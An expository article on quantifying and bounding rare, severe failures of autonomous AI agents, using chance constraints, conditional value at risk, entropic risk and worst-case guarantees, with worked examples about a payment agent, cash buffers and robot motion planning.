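# Bounding Rare, Severe Failures in Autonomous AI Decisions with Chance Constraints, Tail-Risk Measures and Worst-Case Guarantees

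## What a guarantee about rare, severe failures says

An autonomous decision system is a rule that turns inputs into actions without a person approving each action. The rule may be a few lines of arithmetic, as in a thermostat, or a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage. A language model with access to other software is an agent, and it can move money or delete files. The *loss* of a decision is the number the designer assigns to how bad its outcome is.

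People mostly judge AI agents by their average success rate on a set of tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this measure does not distinguish a harmless formatting slip from a deleted file. Older engineering fields set limits on how often severe failures may happen. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. SIL 4, the strictest grade in an international standard for safety equipment, requires a rarely used device, such as an emergency shutdown system, to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing dangerously each time it is needed.

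Operations research (the mathematics of planning under constraints) and control theory (the mathematics of steering machines) provide exact tools for bounding rare, severe failures. Some limit how often a loss may exceed a threshold, some limit the average size of the worst losses, and some rule out a bad outcome under every condition in a stated set. A small example shows how these guarantees differ.

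### A payment agent with two policies

In a hypothetical example, an agent approves 10,000 payments a day for a large company, which can run it under either of two policies. Under policy A, the agent loses €1,000 on 5% of payments, perhaps by paying small invoices twice. Under policy B, it loses €100,000 on 0.05% of payments, perhaps by sending large transfers to fraudsters. All other payments cause no loss.

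The average loss per payment is 0.05 × €1,000 = €50 under A and 0.0005 × €100,000 = €50 under B. On a typical day there are about 500 small losses under A and about five large ones under B, and the expected daily loss is €500,000 in both cases. These rates keep the arithmetic simple, though no company would tolerate them for long.

The setting is close to current practice. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that personal AI assistants now buy things with their users' cards, though the number of transactions is still small and JPMorgan Chase has been blocking some of them. Singh's *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* describes a trial in which agents from two companies carried out simulated currency transactions. The system automatically approved requests within set limits and rejected the rest or passed them to a person.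 Payment errors are also a known weakness. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models in a customer-service simulation, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

### Distributions, quantiles, tails and confidence

The loss on the next payment is unknown until the agent has acted. In probability theory, it is a random variable, meaning a number attached to each possible outcome. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard example of a die, whose faces are numbered 1 to 6. The *distribution* of the loss is the probability of each possible value. For policy A, the loss is zero with probability 95% and €1,000 with probability 5%.

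The 99% *quantile* is the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 99%. Under A it is €1,000, because only 95% of payments lose less than that. Under B it is zero, because 99.95% of payments lose nothing. The *tail* is the bad end of the loss distribution, for instance the worst 1% of cases. All of B's losses lie in that worst 1%, beyond the 99% quantile, so the quantile does not reflect them.

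A guarantee also needs a *confidence* level, because an auditor has to infer the distribution of a real agent's losses from a sample, which can mislead. Suppose the auditor checks 100 randomly chosen payments and certifies a failure rate below 0.01% whenever all 100 are clean. Under policy B the true rate is 0.05%, yet all 100 payments are clean with probability 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, so the auditor would issue a false certificate in about 95 audits out of 100. The probability that a guarantee computed from random samples is false is its *certificate error*, written δ, and a usable procedure keeps it at 1% or lower. A customer can't interpret a supplier's "99%" without knowing whether it refers to the failure rate of future payments or to the chance that the auditor's sample produced a false certificate.

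### Four exact meanings of "safe"

Suppose the company sets a *severity threshold* τ of €500, so that any larger loss counts as a failure, and a *tolerated rate* α of 1%. A limit on frequency then requires

P(L > τ) ≤ α,

where L is the loss and the left-hand side is the *violation probability*. Policy A has a violation probability of 5% and fails. Policy B has one of 0.05% and passes easily. If the company looks instead at the most that a single payment can lose, the order turns round: €1,000 under A against €100,000 under B. On the average loss the two policies tie.

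*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) acknowledges that there is no single concise definition of safety for AI and autonomous systems. But when losses can be quantified, safety can be defined precisely in one of four ways.

| Meaning of "safe" | What has to be small | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean loss over all payments | €50 | €50 |
| Frequency | Share of payments that lose more than €500 | 5% | 0.05% |
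| Tail average | Mean loss over the worst 1% of payments | €1,000 | €5,000 |
| Worst case | Largest possible loss on one payment | €1,000 | €100,000 |

Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, compares these criteria and finds fault with most of them. He argues that nobody will be content for a constraint to hold only on average if it represents the safety of a building or the avoidance of bankruptcy. Averages suit long-run operation, where good and bad results cancel out. A company could reasonably be indifferent between A and B if it had large reserves, but not if a single loss of €100,000 would put it out of business.

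Worst-case criteria need no probabilities, but they may leave no acceptable decision. No building withstands every conceivable earthquake, and an agent that approves any payments at all can probably be fooled by some invoice. Rockafellar objects that frequency limits take too little account of whether a violation is an inconvenience or a disaster. For example, Policy B would still pass such a limit if its loss rose from €100,000 to €100 million. The tail average, known as conditional value at risk, does depend on the size of the losses.

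The same policy can also pass or fail a frequency limit depending on the τ and α the designer chooses. With τ = €500 and α = 0.01%, both policies fail. With τ = €2,000 and the same α, A passes and B fails, the reverse of the first result.

Akella and colleagues sort the methods of control engineering into worst-case, risk-neutral and risk-aware approaches, and they put failure probabilities in the risk-neutral group, next to averages. A probability is itself the average of a variable that equals 1 when the failure happens and 0 when it does not. A frequency limit therefore limits the average of a cruder loss that records only whether a payment crossed the threshold.

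More elaborate scores can have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues rate an agent's safety by subtracting from one the product of the probability of a violation and its expected severity. If severity is measured in euros, that product is the average loss, which is €50 for both policies. Their own scale assigns 0.25 to a low-severity violation and 1.0 to a high-severity one. If A's losses count as low and B's as high, the product is 0.0125 for A and 0.0005 for B, so B looks 25 times safer. They recognise the danger and call safety violations a "tail phenomenon", keep them out of the overall reliability score, and also report violations by severity.

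### Written models and sampled outputs

The classical tools were developed for systems whose behaviour an engineer can write down. For a drone, equations give the next position and speed from the current ones, the motor command and a disturbance such as wind. The controller is typically a fixed formula, so the same sensor reading produces the same command, and randomness comes from outside the controller. An engineer who can describe the wind with a probability distribution or a range of values can then calculate or bound the loss.

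A generative model normally adds chance of its own. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the procedure. The model works in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Aboulalaâ pictures a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as the probabilities, and a dart that lands on it at random. The token whose piece the dart hits joins the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it:

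P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1}).

Operators can change the token probabilities before each draw. A low *temperature* raises the high probabilities and lowers the low ones, but every token keeps some positive probability. *Truncation* sets the lowest probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. The choice matters because small probabilities add up over a single answer. In Aboulalaâ's example, implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99.9999%, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

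Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, see a basic mismatch between payment systems, which settle by fixed rules, and agents, which may answer the same prompt in different ways. Financial users typically set the temperature very low for this reason, which reduces the variation but does not eliminate it. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero wherever a model allowed it, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Even without random sampling, rounding effects and server load can change an output. Perfect repeatability would not rule out failures either, because an agent can make the same mistake every time.

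Both the inputs that arrive and the outputs that the model draws are therefore random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of chance by defining risk for one fixed input, as the probability that the model produces an output that a *judge*, in this case a classifier, classifies as harmful. The violation probability of the whole system is the average of these single-input risks over the inputs it receives.

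Policy B's 0.05% error rate could arise in two ways. One invoice in 2,000 might have a feature that fools the agent every time, or every invoice might carry a 1-in-2,000 chance of going wrong. Running each invoice once cannot distinguish these cases. Running the agent twice on each invoice and comparing the answers would expose nearly every error in the second case, provided the runs are independent, but none in the first.

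The model's own probabilities do not fill the gap, because they are probabilities of tokens. Aboulalaâ stresses that a high probability means a token is typical, not necessarily correct. If the model gives "approve" a probability of 99%, it does not follow that the invoice is 99% likely to be genuine. Equations relate the drone's command to the loss, but nobody has written down such a relation for the payment agent, where the loss depends on what the text means and on what then happens in the world.

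### The parts of a guarantee

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) defines a guarantee as a falsifiable property of a deployed system that follows from a theoretical or computational analysis. An assumption is a condition the analysis needs for the guarantee to hold. The analysis proves a result about a model of the system, and that result applies to the real system only if the assumptions are true there. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on machines under computer control, and found that engineers rarely state what they assume about neural networks.

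*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which deals with a Chinese word that covers both safety and security, asks of any such claim what exactly it asserts, within which system boundary, against which class of risk and on what evidence. For rare, severe failures, anyone who offers a guarantee has to state five things:

1. What counts as a failure. This includes the loss, the threshold τ and the judge, meaning the person, rule or classifier that decides whether an output has failed.
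2. Over which distribution or set the claim holds. A frequency, an average or a tail average needs a distribution of cases, while a worst-case claim needs a set of conditions.
3. At what level. This may be a tolerated rate α, a ceiling on the average or the tail average, or a largest permitted loss.
4. With what certificate error δ. It is zero for a proof that uses no random samples.
5. Under which assumptions.

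A complete guarantee for the payment agent might read as follows. For payments like last quarter's, the probability that a payment loses more than €500 is at most 1%, with losses determined by the accounts department's review after 90 days. The sampling procedure used to obtain this bound gives a false result with probability at most 0.1%. The guarantee assumes that the auditors sampled at random and that neither the mix of payments nor the agent's software has changed since.

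Policy B could meet that guarantee even with its €100,000 losses, because the guarantee doesn't limit the size of a loss above €500. The last assumption is also the easiest to break, because fraudsters who learn which invoices get through will send more of them, and the mix of payments will no longer match what the auditors sampled.

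## Chance constraints and how often a limit may be broken

A chance constraint turns a limit on frequency into a condition that a decision has to meet. Write x for the decision, c(x) for its cost and L(x) for the random loss that follows from it. The designer then solves

minimise c(x) subject to P(L(x) ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α.

This is the limit P(L > τ) ≤ α, stated in terms of the cases where L does not exceed τ. Without it, the x that minimizes the objective would usually include no precautions.

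### From heating oil to joint constraints

Chance constraints came from work on scheduling heating oil production, described by Charnes, Cooper and Symonds in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958). Demand for heating oil depends on the weather. According to *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972), by Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, the work for Standard Oil of New Jersey began as a game against nature, which assumed the weather would always be the worst possible for the plan. They dropped this model because weather is not a "clairvoyant malevolent competitor". The company's policy was to meet all demand, but it had failed to do so on several past occasions, so they looked for a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

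In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) extended the approach to sequences of decisions. In this setting, x is a rule for acting on what has happened so far, such as setting January's output according to December's sales. They proposed finding the ideal probability distributions first, then approximating them with rules of a prescribed form.

Most plans must respect more than one limit. Suppose a company keeps separate reserves for two accounts, and each reserve runs short on 1% of days. At least one account is then short on 1.99% of days if the shortages are independent, but on only 1% if they always coincide. A *single* chance constraint on each account permits both situations. A *joint* chance constraint caps at α the probability that at least one limit is broken. With m limits, the designer can enforce it by allowing each a rate of α/m, because the probability that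 at least one fails is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. This satisfies the joint constraint but is stricter than necessary when failures tend to coincide, as is dividing α over the time steps of a long task.

In *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965), Miller and Wagner asked when a joint constraint is a concave function of the decision, meaning that its graph never dips below the straight line between two of its points. Most solution methods of the time relied on concavity. With random demands, concavity fails for many common distributions, but taking logarithms restores it in an important class of problems. Miller and Wagner also found that the joint constraint is not concave when the coefficients on the decisions are normally distributed.

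Prékopa, in *Logarithmic concave measures with application to stochastic programming* (1971), widened the class. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for the normal, exponential and uniform distributions. For such a distribution and any convex sets A and B,

P(λA + (1 − λ)B) ≥ P(A)^λ × P(B)^(1 − λ), for λ between 0 and 1.

If two production plans each meet random demand with probability at least 1 − α, the right-hand side of the inequality is at least 1 − α, so any weighted average of the two plans also meets demand with at least that probability. An algorithm can then improve a plan in small steps without stopping at one that is only locally optimal.

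### The normal case and a cash buffer

One case has an exact and convenient solution. Suppose the loss is a weighted sum, L(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, and the coefficients a are jointly normal with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coefficient varies and how they move together. The sum is then also normal, with mean μᵀx and standard deviation √(xᵀΣx). It stays within τ with probability at least 1 − α exactly when τ lies at least z standard deviations above the mean, where z is the 1 − α quantile of the standard normal distribution:

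μᵀx + z √(xᵀΣx) ≤ τ.

For α up to 50%, z is not negative and the left-hand side is convex in x, so standard software solves the problem quickly. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, credit this result to Kataoka (1963) and suspect that no other kind of chance constraint is as easy to solve.

Consider a company that holds a cash buffer against each day's outflows, which are normally distributed with a mean of €100,000 and a standard deviation of €20,000. A violation is a day on which outflows exceed the buffer. The smallest buffer that keeps the probability of a violation at or below α is €100,000 + €20,000z, where z is the standard normal quantile at 1 − α. For α = 1%, z is 2.33 and the buffer is about €147,000. For α = one in a million, z is 4.75 and the buffer is about €195,000. Reducing the permitted violation rate by a factor of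 10,000 therefore requires only about a third more cash.

Now suppose that outflows follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has tail probabilities that fall only with the cube of the distance from the centre. Its standard form has variance 3, so a standard deviation of 20 requires a scale of 20/√3, or 11.5. The standard form's 99% quantile is 4.54 and its one-in-a-million quantile is 103.3.

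| Tolerated rate α | Buffer, normal outflows | Buffer, Student t outflows |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 133 | 127 |
| 1% | 147 | 152 |
| 0.01% | 174 | 256 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 195 | about 1,290 |

At 5% the heavy-tailed distribution needs the smaller buffer, because more of its variance comes from rare extremes. The two buffers differ by about 4% at 1% and by a factor of more than six at one in a million, even though the distributions have the same mean and variance. A million days is about 2,700 years, and no company has records that long, so the bottom row depends almost entirely on the assumed tail shape.

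If the company holds 195 because it assumes normally distributed outflows, but they follow the t distribution, the buffer fails with probability 0.19% a day, or about once in 530 days. That is nearly 1,900 times the tolerated rate.

### Why the general problem is hard

One obstacle outside the normal case is that the set of acceptable decisions may not be *convex*, meaning that the straight line between two acceptable decisions can pass through unacceptable ones. Suppose two accounts each need 100 on ordinary days, but the first needs 500 on an exceptional 1% of days and the second needs 500 on a different 1%. Under a joint constraint with α = 1%, buffers of 500 and 100 are acceptable, and so are buffers of 100 and 500, because each pair fails on only 1% of days. The midpoint, 300 and 300, is unacceptable because it fails on both kinds of exceptional day, which make up 2% of days.

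The company has to choose which exceptional days to leave uncovered, and the number of possible choices grows rapidly with the number of scenarios. With 1,000 equally likely scenarios and α = 1%, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick the ten that may fail. Geng and Xie cite proofs that the general problem is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can solve every large instance in reasonable time. Under the same assumption, no fast algorithm can guarantee a cost within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost.

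The other obstacle is computing the probability that a constraint holds. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) gives an example that is intractable even though the acceptable set is convex. The coefficients of a single linear constraint are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so together they form a random point in a box. The probability that the constraint holds is the volume of the part of the box on one side of a hyperplane. Khachiyan proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute this volume to high accuracy in time polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of digits. Simulation can estimate the probability, but it needs too many samples when α is very small.

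### Replacing the constraint with a stricter convex one

Nemirovski and Shapiro avoid both obstacles by imposing a stricter condition that is computationally tractable. Let Z = L(x) − τ be the loss minus the threshold, so that a violation means Z > 0. The construction has four steps.

1. Write the violation probability as the average of an indicator, which is 1 if Z > 0 and 0 otherwise.
2. Choose a *generating function* ψ that is convex, never negative and never decreasing, with ψ(0) = 1 and ψ(z) > 1 for positive z. It lies on or above the indicator everywhere, so P(Z > 0) ≤ E[ψ(Z)], where E denotes the average.
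3. Divide Z by a positive scale t. The sign of Z stays the same, so P(Z > 0) ≤ E[ψ(Z/t)] for every t, and some values of t give a much tighter bound than others.
4. Require the bound to be at most α for some t. Multiplying by t gives t E[ψ(Z/t)] − tα ≤ 0. If the loss is convex in x, the left-hand side is convex in x and t together, and an algorithm can optimise the decision and the scale at the same time.

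Every x that passes this test satisfies the original chance constraint. The approximation is *conservative* because it also rejects some acceptable decisions. The tightest choice of ψ is max(1 + z, 0), which leads to conditional value at risk. But conditional value at risk is often hard to compute exactly, and the exponential function ψ(z) = eᶻ can be far easier to work with.

For the cash buffer with normal outflows, Z is the outflow minus the buffer x, and E[e^(Z/t)] equals exp((100 − x)/t + 200/t²). Requiring this to be at most α, taking logarithms and choosing the best t gives

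x ≥ 100 + 20 √(2 ln(1/α)).

The formula gives about 161 when α is 1% and 205 when it is one in a million. The exact answers are 147 and 195, so the company holds 5–10% more cash than it needs, but the formula also works where no exact answer is available.

Nemirovski and Shapiro call the exponential version the *Bernstein approximation*, after the mathematician who bounded sums of independent variables in this way. It applies when the excess has the form

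Z = g₀(x) + ξ₁g₁(x) + … + ξ_d g_d(x),

where the ξ's are the random quantities. They must be independent of one another, and the average of e^(sξ) must be finite and easy to compute for each of them. The functions g must be convex in x, and those that multiply a ξ that can be negative must be linear apart from a constant. Independence turns the average of the exponential into a product and its logarithm into a sum, so a problem in d dimensions reduces to d one-dimensional calculations:

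g₀(x) + t Λ₁(g₁(x)/t) + … + t Λ_d(g_d(x)/t) + t ln(1/α) ≤ 0 for some t > 0,

with Λⱼ(s) the logarithm of the average of e^(sξⱼ).

Suppose that 100 independent payments each deviate from forecast by up to €1,000 in either direction, with an average deviation of zero. Covering the worst case takes a reserve of €100,000 above the forecast. If the reserve may fall short with probability α, a slightly looser version of the Bernstein bound, which uses only the ranges and averages, gives €1,000 × √100 × √(2 ln(1/α)), or about €52,600 when α is one in a million. But if one shared cause pushes all the payments up or down together by the full €1,000, with equal probability, that reserve falls short half the time. Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, calls independence the actual bottleneck of the method. A designer who can trace the dependence to a few independent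 common factors can treat those factors as the random quantities instead.

Heavy tails also limit the exponential test. If outflows follow a Student t distribution, the average of e^(Z/t) is infinite, so no buffer is large enough to pass. Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart (2024), in *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-Tailed Chance Constrained Optimization*, point out that standard techniques of convex analysis fail for the same reason, and they use targeted simulation instead.

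Nemirovski and Shapiro tested the approximation on a portfolio of one riskless and 64 risky assets. They maximised the profit that the portfolio would reach with 95% probability. The random returns were sums of log-normal variables, for which the exponential average is again infinite, so they rounded each variable down to a finite list of values. Because this understates returns, the answer remains safe. The profit level reached with 95% probability was 5.86% for the Bernstein solution and 5.57% for a method based on 14,684 sampled scenarios. No solution could have exceeded about 8% at that probability, and a portfolio that had to be safe in every case would have earned nothing.

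In 10,000 simulated trials, the Bernstein portfolio missed its promised profit only 0.2% of the time, although the constraint allowed 5%. Entering a looser rate of 30% into the formula raised the promised profit to 6.89%, and simulation showed misses in 4.3% of trials. This tuning works only if the allowed miss rate, α, is large enough to measure by simulation. The untuned formula doesn't depend on simulation, and at α = 0.1% the promised profit was still 4.45%.

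### What a smaller tolerated rate costs

Engineers and investors work with very small failure rates. Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart (2024), in *Optimization under Rare Events*, give rates of about 10⁻⁴ for defaults in investment-grade portfolios, 10⁻⁵ for ultra-reliable 5G networks and sometimes 10⁻⁹ for bridges and aircraft control. They analyse how the best achievable profit shrinks as the allowed failure rate α approaches zero, for problems in which profit and losses both grow in proportion to the decision.

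The simplest case is a company with a fixed reserve that chooses how much business to take on. If the tail is light, so that −ln P(L > r) grows roughly like r^β, the maximum profit shrinks like (ln(1/α))^(−1/β), where β is 2 for normal losses and 1 for exponential ones. If the tail is heavy, with P(L > r) falling like r^(−k), the maximum profit shrinks like α^(1/k). To leading order, tightening α from 1% to one in a million divides profit by 1.7 under normal losses, by 3 under exponential losses, and by more than 21 under a power law with k = 3, the tail index of the Student t distribution above.

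With both light and heavy tails, the problem approaches a convex one as α shrinks, so nonconvexity, one of the two obstacles, disappears in the limit. Under light tails, however, the solution of the limiting problem can break the original constraint. In one example with n independent risks, its violation probability is n times too high. The designer can avoid this by scaling the decision down slightly. Under heavy tails, the limiting solution keeps the violation probability within α asymptotically.

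The laws also imply that conditional value at risk, the tightest convex approximation, achieves the best possible profit in the limit under light tails. Under a power law, it achieves only a fraction 1 − 1/k of that profit, or two-thirds for k = 3.

### A robot that plans around moving obstacles

*CC-VPSTO* (Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) uses a chance constraint to plan a robot's motion among obstacles that move unpredictably. The decision x is a short list of points the robot will pass through, and the objective to be minimized depends mainly on how long the motion takes. The constraint is joint over time, meaning that the probability of touching any obstacle at any moment of the planned path must be at most α.

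The planner draws N possible futures for the obstacles, simulates each candidate path against all of them and counts the collisions. An evolutionary search then improves the candidates and heavily penalises any path with more than k collisions. The cut-off k is the largest count for which a path with a true collision rate of α would produce k or fewer collisions with probability at most δ. A cut-off of αN would be too lenient, because a path slightly over the limit would pass about half the time. For α = 5%, δ = 5% and N = 100, the planner accepts at most one collision. With N = 1,000 it accepts up to 38, which is proportionally much closer to the nominal limit of 50.

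This calculation is exact for a path chosen without using the samples, but here the search uses them and may settle on a path that happens to suit those sampled futures. Brudermüller and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their rule is a heuristic unless the planner tests the finished path on fresh samples.

In simulations with one obstacle at an uncertain position, each of 100,000 planned paths per setting was tested on 10,000 new obstacle positions. The goal was for at most 5% of paths to exceed α, the allowed probability of collision, and about 5% did. With a more irregular distribution of positions and 1,000 paths per setting, 2.6% of paths exceeded α when it was set to 5%, and 6.9% did when it was set to 20%, slightly more than intended. Raising α from 5% to 20% shortened the average motion by about 41%.

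With four or five moving obstacles, the robot replanned four times a second and had no collisions in 1,000 runs per environment at tolerated rates up to 5%. A planner that avoided only the average predicted path of each obstacle collided in half of the runs in the hardest environment. Finally, a real robot arm had to cross a conveyor belt on which a box kept changing direction at random. The arm replanned three times a second from 100 samples. Collisions were rare over 70 runs per setting, even when α was high. There were fewer at α = 20% than at 10%, probably by chance because the test was so small.

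Actual collision rates fell well below α because the constraint applies to each plan, but the robot follows only the start of a plan before making a new one. The tests also gave the planner an accurate model of how the obstacles move. They show that the method can run in real time, but they do not test it with a wrongly assumed distribution, the error that made the cash buffer fail.

### How far the loss exceeds the threshold

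Brudermüller and colleagues restrict their method to settings where violations are "undesirable but not catastrophic". This fits Rockafellar's objection that frequency limits take too little account of how bad a violation is. A buffer of 195 under the normal distribution and one of 1,290 under the Student t both meet the one-in-a-million limit, but when outflows exceed the buffer, the average shortfall is about 4 under the normal and about 600 under the Student t. Blanchet and colleagues attribute the lost profit under heavy tails to the same cause. Under heavy tails, the overshoot stays in proportion to the limit however small α becomes, whereas under light tails it becomes negligible relative to the limit.

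Optimisation can make the problem worse. Suppose the company with two accounts leaves the second account's exceptional days uncovered but pays for insurance that caps its losses on those days. Those days count as violations with or without the insurance, so an algorithm that minimises cost will cancel it, and the violation probability will still be exactly 1%.

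## Conditional value at risk and how bad the worst cases are

Also limiting the company's average shortfall on the worst days could lead the algorithm to keep the insurance. Without insurance, the second account is 400 short on 1% of days. Insurance that caps each shortfall at 50 would reduce the average over those days to 50.

The average over the worst cases is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which many authors call expected shortfall. Its definition builds on *value at risk* (VaR), the quantile of the loss:

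VaR_α(L) = the smallest t for which P(L ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α.

The chance constraint P(L > τ) ≤ α is the same condition as VaR_α(L) ≤ τ. CVaR averages the quantiles at α and at every smaller rate:

CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(L) du.

*Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases and CVaR as the expected loss in those cases.

When many cases share the same loss, "the average loss beyond VaR" is ambiguous. Under policy B, VaR at 1% is zero. The average of all losses above zero is €100,000, while the average of all losses at or above zero is €50, the ordinary mean. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, resolve this by splitting the block of equal losses. B's worst 1% of payments then consists of the 0.05% that lose €100,000 and 0.95% that lose nothing, so its CVaR is 0.05 × €100,000 = €5,000.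 Under policy A, 5% of payments lose €1,000, so every payment in the worst 1% loses that amount and CVaR is €1,000.

The chance constraint with a threshold of €500 rejected A and accepted B. A ceiling of €2,000 on CVaR does the opposite.

CVaR is also less sensitive than VaR to the choice of α. B's VaR jumps from zero to €100,000 as α falls from 0.051% to 0.049%, but its CVaR rises only from about €98,000 to €100,000.

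### A formula that makes CVaR easy to minimise

In 1999 Rockafellar and Uryasev showed, in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, that

CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊]/α },

where (L − t)₊ is the amount by which L exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. One can read t as a reserve. Each euro of reserve costs one euro, and each euro of expected loss beyond the reserve costs 1/α euros. Adding a euro to the reserve saves P(L > t)/α, which is worth it as long as P(L > t) is above α. The cheapest reserve is therefore VaR, and the total cost at that point is CVaR.

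Both policies have an average loss of €50, so with α = 1% the expression equals €50/0.01 = €5,000 at t = 0 for each. Under A, raising t to €1,000 lowers the expression to €1,000. Under B, each extra euro of reserve saves only five cents, so the minimum stays at €5,000.

If the loss L(x) is convex in the decision x, the excess (L(x) − t)₊ is convex in x and t together. Averaging preserves convexity, as does minimising over t, so CVaR is convex in x.

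With N sampled scenarios, the designer minimises

t + (u₁ + … + u_N)/(αN), subject to u_k ≥ 0 and u_k ≥ L_k(x) − t for every k.

When the losses and the limits on x are linear, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Every scenario counts in proportion to how far its loss exceeds t, so the company no longer has to choose which scenarios to leave uncovered.

The solution also gives the VaR of the chosen decision, though another decision may have a lower VaR. For normally distributed returns, Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that minimising variance, VaR or CVaR gives the same portfolio if α is at most 50% and the constraint on average return is binding. The choice of measure matters when losses are skewed or heavy-tailed.

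### Why a CVaR limit implies the chance constraint

Suppose that CVaR_α(L) ≤ τ. Quantiles can only rise as the rate u shrinks, so every VaR_u(L) in the average is at least VaR_α(L). Hence VaR_α(L) ≤ CVaR_α(L) ≤ τ, and

P(L ≤ τ) ≥ P(L ≤ VaR_α(L)) ≥ 1 − α.

The converse fails: policy B satisfies the chance constraint at €500 with a CVaR ten times as high.

Nemirovski and Shapiro prove that no generating function ψ gives a tighter bound than CVaR. Because ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 1, its graph lies on or above some line 1 + az. It is also never negative, so ψ(z) ≥ max(1 + az, 0). The slope a must be positive for the bound to be useful, and the free scale t absorbs it, so no ψ gives a tighter bound than max(1 + z, 0). Substituting this function into the construction and dividing by α gives exactly the condition CVaR_α(L) ≤ τ.

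The result covers only bounds of this type, and an exact solution can do better where one exists. The cash buffer shows the differences, in thousands of euros:

| Condition on the buffer | Normal, α = 1% | Normal, one in a million | Student t, α = 1% | Student t, one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chance constraint | 147 | 195 | 152 | about 1,290 |
| CVaR of outflows within the buffer | 153 | 199 | 181 | about 1,890 |
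| Exponential bound | 161 | 205 | none suffices | none suffices |

At α = 1% the heavy tail raises the CVaR buffer by 18%, against 4% for the exact one.

### Coherence and diversification

Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999) with starting the axiomatic theory of risk measures. A measure ρ is *coherent* if it meets four conditions, stated here for losses:

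- Monotonicity: if L₁ ≤ L₂ in every case, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂).
- Subadditivity: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂).
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(hL) = hρ(L) for h > 0.
- Translation: adding a certain loss c raises ρ by c.

Acerbi and Tasche defend subadditivity with the example of a bank that sets capital for each branch separately. A regulator needs to know that the branches' total capital is enough for the whole bank.

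VaR can break this condition. Suppose a company can lend €100,000 to one supplier or €50,000 to each of two, and each supplier has an independent 0.8% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. With one supplier, losses occur in fewer than 1% of cases, so VaR at 1% is zero. With two, the chance of at least one default is 1.59%, so VaR is €50,000. VaR is therefore lower when the lending is concentrated, even though splitting the loan cuts the chance of losing everything from 0.8% to 0.0064%. Splitting the loan lowers CVaR from €80,000 to about €50,300.

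Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR is subadditive using sorted samples. From n joint outcomes of two losses, they select the w = αn outcomes with the largest combined loss. Over those outcomes, the first loss totals at most the sum of its own w largest values, and the same holds for the second. Dividing by w shows that the CVaR of the combined loss is at most the sum of the two individual CVaRs. The argument fails if one instead averages every loss at or above the sample quantile, because ties can then bring in more than w outcomes.

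Because CVaR is coherent, it can also be interpreted as a worst-case average loss. Under a technical condition, a coherent measure equals the highest average loss over some set of distributions (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*). For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of any case by at most 1/α. At α = 1%, bad payments can therefore become up to 100 times as common. B's share of bad payments rises from 0.05% to 5%, for an average loss of €5,000, while A's rises from 5% to the maximum of 100%, for an average loss of €1,000. A ceiling on CVaR therefore also limits the average loss if fraudsters change the mix of payments, as long as no kind of payment becomes more than 100 times as common and the loss from each kind stays the same.

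### Entropic risk

CVaR gives equal weight to all the worst cases and none to the rest. *Entropic risk*, which Föllmer and Schied (2008) cover in *Convex and coherent risk measures*, uses every case but weights large losses exponentially:

ρ_θ(L) = (1/θ) ln E[e^(θL)], with θ > 0.

It approaches the average loss as θ goes to zero and the largest possible loss as θ grows. Because θL has no units, 1/θ is an amount of money, roughly the size at which losses begin to count more than proportionally.

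| Scale 1/θ | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | €50 | €86 |
| €10,000 | €52 | €24,860 |
| €1,000 | €82 | €92,400 |

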